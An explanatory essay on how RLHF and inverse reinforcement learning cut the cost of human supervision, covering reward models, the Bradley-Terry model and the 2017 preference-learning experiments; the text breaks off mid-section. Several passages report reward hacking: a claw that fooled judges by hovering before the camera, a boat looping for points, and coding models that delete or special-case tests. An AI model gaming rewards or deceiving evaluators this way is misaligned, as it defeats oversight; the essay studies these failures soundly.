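# How learning from human feedback and inverse reinforcement learning reduce the cost of human supervision

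## Rewards, policies and the cost of a human judgement

Reinforcement learning from human feedback and inverse reinforcement learning train an AI system towards a goal that nobody can write down as a program. In the first, people judge what the system does, usually by picking the better of two attempts. In the second, people do the task themselves and an algorithm infers what they were trying to achieve. Human attention is slow and expensive, and training needs far more evaluations than people could supply, so both methods turn limited evidence about what people want into a scoring rule that the machine uses for the remaining evaluations.

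At every moment, a robot tidying a table receives an observation, such as a camera image, and performs an action, such as closing its gripper. Its *policy* is the rule that turns what it has observed so far into its next action. In modern systems the policy is a neural network, which usually gives a probability for each possible action. A chatbot's policy is the language model itself, and its actions are the pieces of text it produces.

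A *reward function* is a rule that gives each behaviour a number saying how good it is, perhaps plus one for a mug in the sink and minus ten for a broken mug. *Reinforcement learning* trains the policy by trial and error to obtain more reward. The robot makes an attempt, the reward function scores it, and the algorithm adjusts the network so that actions which led to high scores become more likely. Then the robot tries again, often many thousands of times. In the standard formulation, which Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, set out for robots, the algorithm looks for the policy with the highest average value of

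r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and γ a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The designer's intentions appear nowhere in that sum. They enter only through the reward function, and whatever the designer forgot to put there has no influence on training.

### Why hand-written rewards misfire

Somebody now has to write a reward for a tidy table that a computer can calculate from the robot's sensors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) uses cleaning a table as an example of a task where it is unclear how to do this. An obvious candidate is to give more reward the fewer objects the camera can see. A robot could then get the maximum reward by sweeping the crockery on to the floor or draping a cloth over it. The engineer can add penalties for things on the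 floor and for cloths, but there are many other bad ways to clear the camera's view, and most of them will not occur to anyone in advance.

Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, describe one such robot, which earns reward for reducing visible clutter and so may hide things in the wrong cabinets. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, imagine an office-cleaning robot that earns more reward the more cleaning supplies it uses, since using more bleach ordinarily means doing more cleaning, but that learns in training to pour the bleach down the drain.

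Those machines are imaginary, but researchers have seen the same thing happen in real training runs and call it *reward hacking* or *specification gaming*. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated arm that had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm raised that face by flipping the block over instead of stacking it. A full specification would also have had to require, at least, that the red block's top face be above its bottom face and that the bottom face be lined up with the blue block. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, as Dharna and colleagues retell it, the reward was the game's score. The boat circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared, and scored on average 20 per cent more than human players without finishing the race.

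Better algorithms do not solve this problem. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a strong learner may find an intricate loophole that a weak one would have missed, so a small error in the reward can matter more as the learner improves. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) deals with a current case, coding models whose reward comes from running software tests on their work. Known tricks include deleting the tests and writing code that recognises the test inputs, and some agents try to find the finished solution in the project files instead of working it out.

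### Two routes to a learned goal

Most people who cannot define a tidy table can still recognise one, and the first route relies on that. A person watches two short clips of the robot at work and says which is better, without having to define "tidy" or know how a robot arm should move. This judgement is called a *comparison*. After hundreds or thousands of comparisons, an algorithm fits a *reward model*, a learned approximation of the reward function that tends to give higher scores to the clips people preferred. The fit usually assumes the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one clip rises smoothly with the difference in reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning then trains the policy on the reward model's scores. This method is called *preference-based learning*, and for language models it is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

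The second route uses *demonstrations*, records of people doing the task. Someone clears a table twenty times on camera, and an algorithm looks for a reward function that would explain their actions, such as taking plates to the sink but leaving a half-finished jigsaw where it is. This is *inverse reinforcement learning*, or IRL. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave an early treatment of it and defined the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Driving is the classic application. A good driver constantly trades speed against safety and comfort, and *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng) uses driving as an example because the exact trade-off is hard to write down but easy for an expert to demonstrate. IRL doesn't work when nobody can demonstrate the task. Christiano and colleagues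 give the example of a robot with many joints and a body unlike a human one.

The two routes can also work together. In Arbital's *Learn policies or goals?*, Paul Christiano argues that a system trained to earn a person's approval could infer what people value from their behaviour and use this to predict what they will approve of. In his view, it would then need only a little direct feedback, enough to confirm that people approve of actions that lead to what they want.

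### Copying actions is something else

A simpler way to use recordings of people at work is to copy what they did. *Behaviour cloning*, the most basic form of imitation learning, trains a network to predict what an expert did from what the expert saw. It needs no reward function and no trial and error. Unlike IRL, which can start from the same recordings, it does not infer the expert's goal.

Gammelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a robot that must cross a city quickly. A cloned policy may learn to turn right at a particular junction because the expert did, but it has no example to follow at a junction the expert never visited. IRL infers what the expert's routes have in common, such as higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, so the robot can plan new routes with the same qualities. In the table example, a cloned policy has learned to reach left and let go, which no longer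 works if someone moves the sink to the right, but an inferred goal ("plates end up in the sink") still applies. Ng and Russell, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

Cloning's second weakness is that the recordings cover only situations the expert got into, and experts rarely make mistakes. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a slightly misaligned grasp, which leads to a view the training data never contained. The next action is then more likely to be wrong as well, and small errors accumulate. One remedy is to let the robot act, collect the situations it reaches, and ask the expert what to do in each. This works well on many tasks, according to Gammelli and colleagues, but it requires the expert's time in every round of training.

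Language models go through both kinds of training. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) describe the standard sequence in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*. The model first learns to imitate answers written by experts. A reward model then learns from people's preferences between answers, and finally reinforcement learning improves the policy against that reward model. Arbital's *Efficient feedback* describes the limits of using imitation alone to train a question-answering system. Basic imitation gives no credit to a good answer that differs from the recorded one. It also trains the system to answer as a human would, even when the system could give a better answer or should admit ignorance.

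### What supervision costs

The *supervision cost* of a training run is

C = n × t × w

where n is the number of human judgements, t the hours each one takes, and w the price of an hour. For demonstrations, n counts the recordings and t is the time to make one.

Supervision cost is separate from the number of trials the machine runs and from the cost of computing, which covers the chips and electricity used to run and update the policy. A simulated robot can practise all night with nobody watching, which adds to the computing bill but does not change C. The number of judgements equals the number of trials only if a person scores every trial. Christiano and colleagues called that arrangement "prohibitively expensive" for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience.

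Suppose the table robot needs a million trials, and a judge paid $20 an hour takes 30 seconds over each. Judging them all would take about 8,300 hours, more than four years of full-time work for one person, and cost about $167,000. Now suppose people judge only ten thousand trials and a reward model scores the rest.

| | A person judges every trial | A reward model learns from a sample |
|---|---|---|
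| Trials the machine runs | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Human judgements (n) | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Hours of human time (n × t) | about 8,300 | about 83 |
| Supervision cost (C) | about $167,000 | about $1,700 |

The supervision bill falls by 99 per cent, though the computing bill rises a little because somebody has to train the reward model and run it on every trial. Experiments by Christiano and colleagues suggest that savings of this size are realistic. People took 3 to 5 seconds on an average comparison, and a whole training run used between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time, with feedback on less than 1 per cent of what the system did. They estimated that this reduced the human supervision needed by roughly a factor of a thousand.

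Learning by trial and error requires a score for every trial used. A reward model supplies scores for the 990,000 trials that no human judged, so the engineer can train on those too. Without it, the engineer would have to train on the ten thousand judged trials alone. Amodei and colleagues treat that as the baseline to beat, and expect learning to be very slow.

The other obvious way to reduce supervision is to shorten t, the time each judgement takes. In an example from Amodei and colleagues, an office owner might care about how happy they would be with a robot's work after inspecting it in detail for a few hours. Nobody can spend hours on each trial, so the judge answers a quicker question, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. This reduces t to seconds, but it again lets the robot do well by hiding the dirt. Shortening the clips that people judge also saves time only up to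 a point. Christiano and colleagues found that cutting theirs below one or two seconds hardly reduced the time people took to judge them.

### When ten thousand judgements can replace a million

The cheaper method in the table produces the same robot as the more expensive one only if the reward model scores the unjudged trials much as the judges would have. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) makes this its first assumption: a system can learn the user's intentions "to a sufficiently high accuracy". The accuracy needed depends on where the errors fall. A reward model that is right about 99 per cent of a million trials is wrong about ten thousand of them. If the errors are scattered and mild, they may do little harm. But suppose that none of the judged trials involved a cloth, and that the model gives a covered table a very high score. Reinforcement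 learning makes high-scoring behaviour more common, so a mistake that affected a handful of early trials can affect most of the later ones. Average accuracy on a random sample would give little warning of this.

The judgements also have to be sound. Leike and colleagues make a second assumption, that for many tasks judging an outcome is easier than producing it. This seems plausible for a table. They acknowledge that it can fail for a yes-or-no question, where checking the answer may be as much work as finding it, though asking for an explanation as well usually makes judging the easier task again. Even judgements that look easy can be wrong. In one experiment by Christiano's team, a simulated claw that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it appeared to the people watching to be holding it. More judgements from the same camera angle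 would have contained the same error, and the team fixed it by adding visual cues that made depth easier to see.

Timing matters as well, because a policy behaves very differently early and late in training, and a reward model trained only on early trials has to extrapolate to later ones. Christiano and colleagues tested this by collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. On the video game Pong, the resulting policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies. They concluded that people have to give feedback on the current policy's behaviour throughout training, known as *on-policy feedback*. For the table robot, this means that some of the ten thousand judgements must wait until the robot is good enough to make new kinds of mistake. Such judgements are also harder to reuse than labelled photographs, which can train any number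 of image classifiers. Christiano notes in *Efficient feedback* that judgements of one system's behaviour are specific to that system, so the next one may need a fresh set.

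## The argument that efficient supervision is the central problem

If every new system needs new human judgements, their cost limits which training methods anyone can afford. Christiano argues this in his Arbital essay *Efficient feedback*. Amodei and colleagues made a version of the argument in 2016 under the name *scalable oversight*, their term for the problem of training a system properly when its true objective is too expensive to evaluate often.

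1. Nobody can write the intended goal as a program.
2. Only human judgement can supply it.
3. The judgements needed depend on what the current policy does, so stored ones go out of date.
4. Reinforcement learning uses far more evaluations than people can give.

Therefore a training method is usable only so far as it gets by on few judgements.

Neither text describes efficient supervision as the central problem. Christiano wrote that the cost of feedback "may be a long-term obstacle" to methods that need a lot of it, and Amodei's team listed scalable oversight as one of five practical research problems.

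Christiano's running example is the question-answering system, now with a person scoring each reply. There are so many possible replies that a score can stop being useful even for the same system a week later, when training has changed how it answers. The problem is worse in conversation, because users may ask clarifying questions that people rarely ask each other, or explain in great detail what the system just got wrong, and a database of human conversations contains little of either. Labelled photographs avoid this problem because the information an algorithm receives from them does not depend on its behaviour. In *Reinforcement learning and linguistic convention*, Christiano treats this as the most important simplification in ordinary supervised learning.

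He suggested three remedies. The first is a learned evaluator, or reward model, which keeps training alongside the system. It could give absolute scores or compare answers, and he saw an advantage in comparisons because standards have to rise as the system improves. An answer that deserved nine out of ten in the first week may deserve five in the tenth, but it is still better than the answers it beat. The 2017 experiments by Christiano and others put this idea into practice. The second remedy is active learning, which directs human attention to the cases likely to be most informative. The third is semi-supervised learning, which combines a few labelled examples with many unlabelled ones.

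### Seeing the reward only sometimes

Amodei and colleagues, drawing on an informal essay by Christiano, turned the last remedy into a definite problem called *semi-supervised reinforcement learning*. The agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of its episodes (complete attempts at the task), but its performance on all of them counts. The episodes with visible rewards may be chosen at random, or the agent may choose which rewards to ask for. As a first experiment, they proposed a very simple task, such as balancing a pole on a cart with the reward visible in a random tenth of episodes, to test whether the agent could learn nearly as fast as if it saw every reward.

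Unjudged episodes can still teach the agent how the world responds to its actions. They also let it use clues to the reward that are easy to check. Suppose a cleaning robot's true reward is a detailed human evaluation. The robot might learn that the answer to "is the room clean?" predicts that evaluation fairly well, and later that checking for visible dirt is even easier. It also has to learn when each clue is valid. Sweeping a mess under the rug removes the visible dirt but does not improve the detailed evaluation, so a robot that has learned this has no reason to do it. The robot can learn this only if the detailed evaluations sometimes include checking under the rug.

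In *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, Finn and colleagues (2017) trained an agent on control tasks that use camera images, with a reward in some settings and none in others. The algorithm treated the agent's own experience in the rewarded settings as a kind of expert demonstration, and inferred the objective in the unrewarded settings much as inverse reinforcement learning would. This worked better than fitting a reward predictor directly, so the unrewarded practice was useful.

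### How price affects the goal

Expensive supervision is a safety problem as well as a practical one, because a developer who cannot afford good judgements will probably train on a cheaper proxy rather than stop training. The office robot that earns reward for a floor with no visible dirt is an example. Amodei and colleagues expected this to make existing problems worse, since a proxy may not penalise harmful side effects and may reward tricks that a thorough evaluator would catch. The cost of supervision can therefore affect which objective a system is given, so two developers with the same intentions but different budgets could end up with systems that pursue different things.

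An experiment on models cannot test this step's prediction about how developers behave, but Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, measured what happens to a policy when the stand-in is poor. They trained one small language model, Qwen3-8B, to write short stories and another, Claude Haiku 4.5, to plan experiments in alignment research. A much stronger model played the human expert. They first trained with the expert scoring every output, which took around 100,000 judgements. They then replaced the expert with a grader no stronger than the model in training. The expert's ratings of the policy's work rose at first and then fell within a few hundred steps, while the weak grader's scores kept improving. At its peak, the policy had achieved 8 per cent of the improvement from full expert scoring on stories and 39 per cent on research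 plans.

Christiano also thinks that training with more human involvement is generally better for keeping AI under control, so reducing the cost of that involvement would help such methods compete with the alternatives. He thought the cost was already holding back research. For example, training a system to explain its own decisions requires people to judge each attempt, because the right explanation depends on how that particular system works. Explanations that people wrote for other purposes can't replace these judgments. In Arbital's version of the essay, he knew of no work that trained explanations this way, and he thought the expense was the main difficulty.

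### Tasks that a program can check

When the correct answer to a mathematics problem is known, a computer can check a model's answer without human help, which makes training possible on a large scale. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained language models to reason. The company trained one model, R1-Zero, for 10,400 steps with 512 answers in each, or about 5.3 million answers. A rule compared each mathematical result with the correct one, and a compiler ran each program against prepared tests, so no person had to score the answers. The model's accuracy on the AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

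For a large and valuable class of tasks, somebody can write the goal as a program, or at least enough of it to train on. But the rules used to train R1-Zero rewarded only correct answers in the right format, so its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and the model was weak at writing and open-ended questions. To make a general assistant, DeepSeek added reward models for helpfulness and safety. It used the preference-based rewards in only the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps because it had found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

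Much work can't be checked automatically. Ye and Benton mention diplomacy, moral philosophy and alignment research, where no test suite can separate good work from bad. Even in programming, a test suite specifies only part of what the programmer wants, as shown by coding models that delete their tests.

### What a pretrained model already knows

Christiano was writing before language models had been trained on a large share of what people have published. These models have learned a good deal about what people like, and can sometimes judge in their place. DeepSeek trained its helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers that another of its language models had judged. This makes it hard to maintain that *only* human judgement can supply the goal, at least if that means new judgements made for the purpose. The model learned from text that people wrote, but they don't have to be paid again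 for writing it.

The weak graders in Ye and Benton's experiment had the same grading instructions as the expert but no feedback from it. They still produced some improvement, though they left most of it unrealised. The improvement was larger with Haiku than with the smaller Qwen, but the two models had different tasks, so size may not be the whole reason.

In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) used a broad set of exam questions to test how many labels it takes to bring out what a model already knows. Neither 256 nor 1,024 correct labels reliably brought out the knowledge of Llama-3 8B, which has eight billion adjustable numbers, or *parameters*. The same quantities brought out most of the knowledge of the 70-billion-parameter version. GPT-4o mini, a commercial model from OpenAI, reached 92 per cent accuracy with ten labels. Mallen and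 Belrose call this weak evidence that larger models need fewer labels, because OpenAI's earlier training may have made these questions easy for its model.

If the pattern holds for preferences, a capable model could need very few human judgements, mainly to show it which of the many things it knows about people should guide it. But preferences may differ from exam questions, which have right answers. A person choosing between a blunt reply and a tactful one may want something the model cannot work out from general knowledge. People also have to spend time checking whether the model's judgements are good.

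### Old comparisons and new policies

Developers often reuse preference data. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains a policy directly on a stored set of comparisons, without a separate reward model or new attempts by the policy. This would work poorly if comparisons became outdated as soon as they were collected.

In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how much it matters whether training data is fresh. They trained three language models with two rounds of DPO, using either stored pairs of answers or fresh pairs from the model itself, all labelled by the same automatic judge. The table shows the percentage-point change in each model's win rate against a set of reference answers.

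| | Llama-3 8B | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round, stored pairs | +3.1 | +12.7 | +0.2 |
| First round, fresh pairs | +9.5 | +5.6 | −1.6 |
| Second round, stored pairs again | +0.1 | +3.0 | +0.5 |
| Second round, fresh pairs after stored ones | +12.8 | +12.5 | −1.1 |

Llama-3 did better with fresh pairs from the start. Zephyr learned more from stored pairs in the first round and much more from fresh ones afterwards, while Phi-2, the weakest of the three, got worse on fresh pairs in both cases. Sun and colleagues think that a model just starting to learn preferences benefits from variety, which its own answers lack, and that a more advanced model needs high-quality answers. Stored labels therefore go out of date, but some models benefit from them first.

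Training on new answers can help even without new human labels. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, compared policies that learned from a fixed set of comparisons with policies that kept producing new answers for a learned judge to rank. The judge had learned from the same comparisons, so neither kind of policy had additional human information. The policies that produced new answers reached higher peak performance on all four datasets, though both kinds deteriorated if training went on too long. Old judgements evidently keep some of their value when a model applies them to new behaviour.

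A reward model also has to suit the policy it trains. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models could score well on a fixed benchmark and still give worse results in reinforcement learning if they were poorly matched to the policy or trained on prompts from a different source. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) states that data from the current policy can expose ranking mistakes that are harder to see in a fixed dataset.

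So somebody has to go back to the expert at some point. Ye and Benton did this every few hundred steps and retrained the grader on the expert's comments about the policy's latest work. With these updates, they recovered the whole improvement on stories with a third of the expert judgements and on research plans with a tenth. Going back takes time and money, and *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes a compromise in which the current model generates one batch of answers before training resumes, a judge labels the batch, and it is mixed with the stored data. The premise is fair if it means that stored labels lose value as the policy changes, but how quickly they lose it depends on the model, and nobody has a general rule.

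### Five million evaluations

People would have needed about 44,000 hours, or some 22 years of full-time work, to score R1-Zero's 5.3 million answers at 30 seconds each, the rate assumed for the table robot. But at $20 an hour, that work would cost only about $890,000, which a large AI company could afford.

The difficulty of supervision therefore depends on how long each judgement takes and how many people can make it, as well as on the number of judgements. Ye and Benton's yardstick required about 100,000 expert judgements of texts roughly 1,000 words long. If a human researcher spent an hour judging each research plan, that many judgements would take 50 years of full-time work. The people qualified to make them are the same researchers whose work the system was supposed to speed up.

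Much of the recent progress in efficient learning reduces the number of human judgements needed, but reinforcement learning still needs as many evaluations as before. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind updated the reward model and the policy continually as new choices came in, and picked the pairs of answers for which the reward model's predictions were least certain. With fewer than 20,000 choices, their system matched one that had learned from 200,000 choices collected in advance. They projected a thousandfold reduction at a million choices, but this extends a curve far beyond the data, and the "human" choices came from a large reward model that imitated people. People who argue that efficient supervision is the central problem are calling for such reductions, so these results can hardly count against their argument.

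The argument would face a real challenge if models could learn from so few trials that a person could judge every one. Shlegeris (2024), in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, argues that if larger models learn from fewer trials, the best strategy may be to buy far fewer labels than developers do now and spend much more on each. In the formula C = n × t × w, n would fall and t would rise, so the total might not change much. The premise about millions of evaluations would then be false, but supervision could still be the main expense. Shlegeris also points out that the formula omits the effects of delay. Training on the current policy's behaviour works less well if verdicts arrive late, and an AI agent that has to wait for a reviewer's approval gets less done.

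### Better judgements or more of them

Human judgements would often be wrong even if they were free. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that longer answers look more helpful, that judges prefer a fluent wrong answer to a hesitant right one, and that their standards drift over time. Some questions have no single correct preference, because one user wants detail and another finds it tedious. Collecting more judgements averages out individual slips but does not remove a mistake that most judges share, and a policy can learn to exploit that mistake. On this view, the central problem is the quality of judgements rather than their cost. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, accordingly treats the cost of frequent evaluation and the complexity of the behaviour that people have to evaluate as separate difficulties for scalable oversight.

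Shlegeris replies that the quality of supervision often depends on how much time people can spend on it. He expects that, for many of the actions that matter, a person would understand what the AI had done after studying it for long enough. But developers must oversee many actions and have limited time for each. For example, when an AI submits a change to a large program, a reviewer can skim the change in a few minutes, or spend days looking for a hidden vulnerability by studying the surrounding code and everything the AI did along the way. The longer review is better, but reviewers don't have time to do it for every change.

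Mallen and Belrose tested whether a labelling budget is better spent on quality or quantity. They set hypothetical prices of $1 for a correct label and 10 cents for an unreliable label from a small model, then trained Llama-3 8B on simple classification tasks with different mixtures of the two. On budgets of $64 or less, it was best to buy only unreliable labels, because there were too few correct ones to teach the model much. A mixture did best at $256 to $512, and from $1,024 upwards only correct labels were worth buying. Whether quality or quantity was the limit therefore depended on the budget. However, the tasks had known answers, and a small model's errors may not resemble the biases that human judges share.

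Ye and Benton found that the content of an expert's judgements can matter as much as their number. They trained one grader on the expert's full written feedback and another on an equal number of the expert's scores alone. Policies trained with the score-only grader began to get worse within 200 steps in every round, while those trained with the written-feedback grader did much better.

Shlegeris's reply fails for tasks that people could not judge soundly however much time they had. Judges may disagree about what is good, or the work may be too complicated for a person to evaluate directly, which is the problem that Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) set out to address in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. Spending more on the same kind of judging does not help in either case. The four premises support the conclusion that cost is the main limit on tasks that people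 could judge well if they had the time, which is narrower than the conclusion usually drawn from them.

### Demonstrations and the price of an expert

Inverse reinforcement learning began partly as a way to model how animals and people behave, though Ng and Russell also wanted to use it to engineer reward functions. A foraging bee may weigh nectar against flying distance and the risk of being eaten, and a biologist cannot simply assume the weights. Most of the four premises do not apply to this problem. The biologist is not training a policy, so there are no millions of attempts to score, and the inferred weights do not affect how the bee forages. Recording the flights takes some effort, but the harder problem is that several sets of weights may explain the same flights.

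The cost of supervision matters when the aim is to build a machine. A surgeon's time is expensive, and even a willing one can show only a few examples of a rare emergency, so an algorithm that learns from a handful of demonstrations is much more useful than one that needs thousands. Once it has learned from them, reinforcement learning can proceed without the surgeon. Recordings of the demonstrations are also easier to reuse than judgements of one system's behaviour, because they show what the surgeon did rather than what an earlier robot did. This advantage shrinks if the surgeon must also advise on situations that result from the learner's own actions, which Arbital's essay suggests may be necessary in complex domains.

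For other tasks, collecting demonstrations takes almost no extra human time. People already drive to work, for example, so a thousand more journeys can be recorded without asking anything more of them. Amodei and colleagues also valued demonstrations because a robot that starts from near-expert behaviour needs to experiment less, and so has fewer chances to break something while it learns.

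## Learning a reward from comparisons

A person who compares two clips of the table robot answers only "left" or "right", but reinforcement learning needs a number for everything the robot does. Preference-based learning gets these numbers by assuming that people choose roughly as if each clip had a score, then looking for the scores that best explain their choices.

### From choices to numbers

If people always picked the clip they valued more, their choices would show which clip was better but not by how much. In practice they are less consistent when two clips are close in quality, and that inconsistency is useful. If 99 people in 100 prefer clip A to clip B, the gap between them is probably large. If only 55 do, it is probably small. The Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, makes this exact:

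P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(g) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g))

Here r(A) is the total reward of clip A over all its steps, and e is about 2.718. If one clip's reward is 1 higher than the other's, the chance that a person prefers it is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 73 per cent. Christiano and colleagues point out that chess ratings work the same way, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. A reward gap of 1 corresponds to about 174 points on the Elo scale.

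Zeng and colleagues derive the Bradley-Terry formula from a simple model of how people choose. Each time someone looks at an option, they perceive its true reward plus a random error, and they pick whichever option seems better. If the errors are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve, the model gives exactly the Bradley-Terry formula. Researchers had already used similar models to study how people choose between ways of travelling around a city.

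Fitting a reward model means running the formula backwards. The model predicts a probability for each choice that a person made, and training adjusts the model to make those probabilities as high as possible. The quantity that training minimises is the *cross-entropy loss*:

loss = − log P(the choice the person made), summed over all comparisons

| Predicted reward gap | Chance of choosing the higher-scoring clip | Loss if the person chooses it | Loss if the person chooses the other |
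|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

A choice changes the model more when the model gave it a lower probability. If 73 people in 100 prefer A to B, the loss is lowest when A scores about 1 more than B. If 73 in 100 also prefer B to C, A must score about 2 more than C, and the model predicts that 88 per cent of people would choose A over C, although nobody has compared them. A reward model is a neural network that calculates the score from what happens in the clip, so it can also score clips that nobody has compared with anything.

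The formula predicts near-certainty when the gap is large, but a tired judge sometimes presses the wrong button even when the answer is obvious. One such slip would produce a huge loss and distort the fit, so Christiano's team assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, which caps the predicted probability at 95 per cent. If a judge called two clips equally good, the team counted half a vote for each, and it threw out pairs that the judge could not compare. Adding 10 to every reward would leave the predictions unchanged, so the team also rescaled the rewards to have an average of zero and a fixed spread.

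A harder problem arises when judges disagree. Zeng and colleagues give an example in which three judges rank three answers as C, A, B; B, C, A; and A, B, C. Each judge is consistent, yet two out of three prefer A to B, two out of three prefer B to C, and two out of three prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. The Bradley-Terry model's best fit gives all three answers the same score, which loses all the judges' preferences. Some researchers avoid this by learning the probability that one answer beats another, without scores, and then looking for a policy that no other policy beats on average. On a summarisation task, a model trained this way won about 60 per cent of the time against the same model trained with a Bradley-Terry reward, though the method is harder to optimise.

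### Why people compare instead of scoring

Christiano and colleagues found that people were much more consistent when comparing clips than when scoring them, especially on the robot tasks. A rating out of ten would seem to provide more information than a choice between two clips, but "seven" may mean different things to different judges, or to the same judge on different days.

Comparisons can train a reward model better than scores do, even when the scores are perfect. The team tested this by giving the reward model the true total reward of each clip and training it to predict that number. On the robot tasks, this worked much worse than training on comparisons, probably because the rewards varied widely in size. That made the exact numbers hard to predict, whereas a comparison only requires the model to get the order right. On Atari games, the team had removed the problem of scale by reducing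 each reward to little more than its sign, and neither kind of training was consistently better.

### The training loop

In the 2017 method, a policy and a reward model learn at the same time:

1. The policy acts in a simulator and produces recordings of its behaviour.
2. A person watches pairs of clips from these recordings, each 1 to 2 seconds long, and says which is better.
3. The reward model trains on all the comparisons collected so far.
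4. The policy trains by reinforcement learning on the reward model's scores, and its behaviour changes.

These steps run in parallel, so the policy can keep training while a person compares clips. At first, the person has to choose between clips of random movement. If the goal is a backflip, they might choose the clip in which the robot tips slightly further backwards. That is enough for the reward model to start assigning higher rewards to backward rotation. The policy then produces clips in which the robot tips further, so the person has better attempts to compare.

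The team asked people for comparisons often at first and less often later, with the number of questions per training step falling by about half each time the number of steps doubled. This gave the policy a usable reward early but left some human time for the new situations it reached as it improved. Because the reward kept changing, the team also chose reinforcement learning algorithms that handle such changes well.

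The reward model averaged the outputs of three networks, each trained on a different random sample of the comparisons. In an early and crude form of active querying, the algorithm drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed and showed people the pairs on which the networks disagreed most.

The team also had to ensure that the policy was learning from people and not from clues in the simulator. Many simulated tasks end when the robot falls over, and a policy can learn from that ending alone that falling matters. The team removed such endings from the robot tasks and, in the Atari games, hid lost lives and the end of the game from the policy.

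### Robots and Atari games

Christiano and colleagues first used tasks that already had a reward function, which they hid from the policy. This let them compare the result with ordinary training on the true reward. The judges were mostly contractors who had read a one- or two-sentence description of the task. They also ran a version with synthetic comparisons, in which a program always chose the clip with the higher true reward.

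On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match training on the true reward. Human comparisons were 50% to 100% as efficient as synthetic ones generated by a program, depending on the task. With 1,400 synthetic comparisons, the policy did slightly better than with the true reward. The team suggested that the learned reward also gave credit for behaviour that usually comes before success, so the policy received useful hints earlier. But on one task, with a four-legged robot called Ant, human comparisons worked much better than synthetic ones. The team had asked the human judges to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright, which turned out to help it learn to walk.

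Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each, were more mixed:

| Game | Result |
|---|---|
| Pong, BeamRider | 3,300 synthetic comparisons matched or nearly matched training on the true score |
| Seaquest | Synthetic comparisons came close to the true score's result, but learning was slower |
| Q*bert | Synthetic comparisons came close but slowly; with human comparisons the policy never beat the first level |
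| Space Invaders, Breakout | The policy improved a lot but never matched training on the true score |
| Enduro | Human comparisons beat training on the true score with the same type of algorithm |

In Enduro, a racing game, a policy that acts at random rarely passes another car and so rarely scores. People rewarded any progress towards passing one, which gave the policy something to learn from. In Q*bert, the short clips may have been confusing to watch. On most games, human comparisons did about as well as synthetic ones or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40 per cent fewer synthetic ones. But each human result came from a single training run, while the synthetic results were averages of three runs on Atari and five on the robots. So a difference between human and synthetic results on any one game could be luck.

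The team then tested the method on its intended use, goals with no reward function. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the policy accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience in that time. The researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, but it produced a less elegant flip. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons, and a policy for Enduro learned to keep level with other cars from about 1,300. These behaviours had no true score to measure, so the evidence for them is video. The researchers gave the feedback themselves and may have been better teachers than contractors.

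Christiano and colleagues give two figures for the share of the policy's interactions on which people gave feedback. The figure is less than 1 per cent in both the preprint and conference versions of the paper, but about 0.1 per cent in the abstract on the website of NeurIPS, the conference where they presented it. On the Atari games, 5,500 comparisons of two 25-step clips cover 275,000 of 50 million steps, or 0.55 per cent, which fits the figure in the paper. People therefore watched about one step in 180, so the reported reduction of "roughly 3 orders of magnitude" is generous for Atari if one counts the steps that people watched.

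In a follow-up, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) combined comparisons with demonstrations to train policies on nine games without access to the score. The policies beat a pure imitation method on seven games and played better than humans on two.

### Removing one part at a time

Christiano and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time to find out which ones mattered. They used synthetic comparisons in these tests, so the results do not reflect human error.

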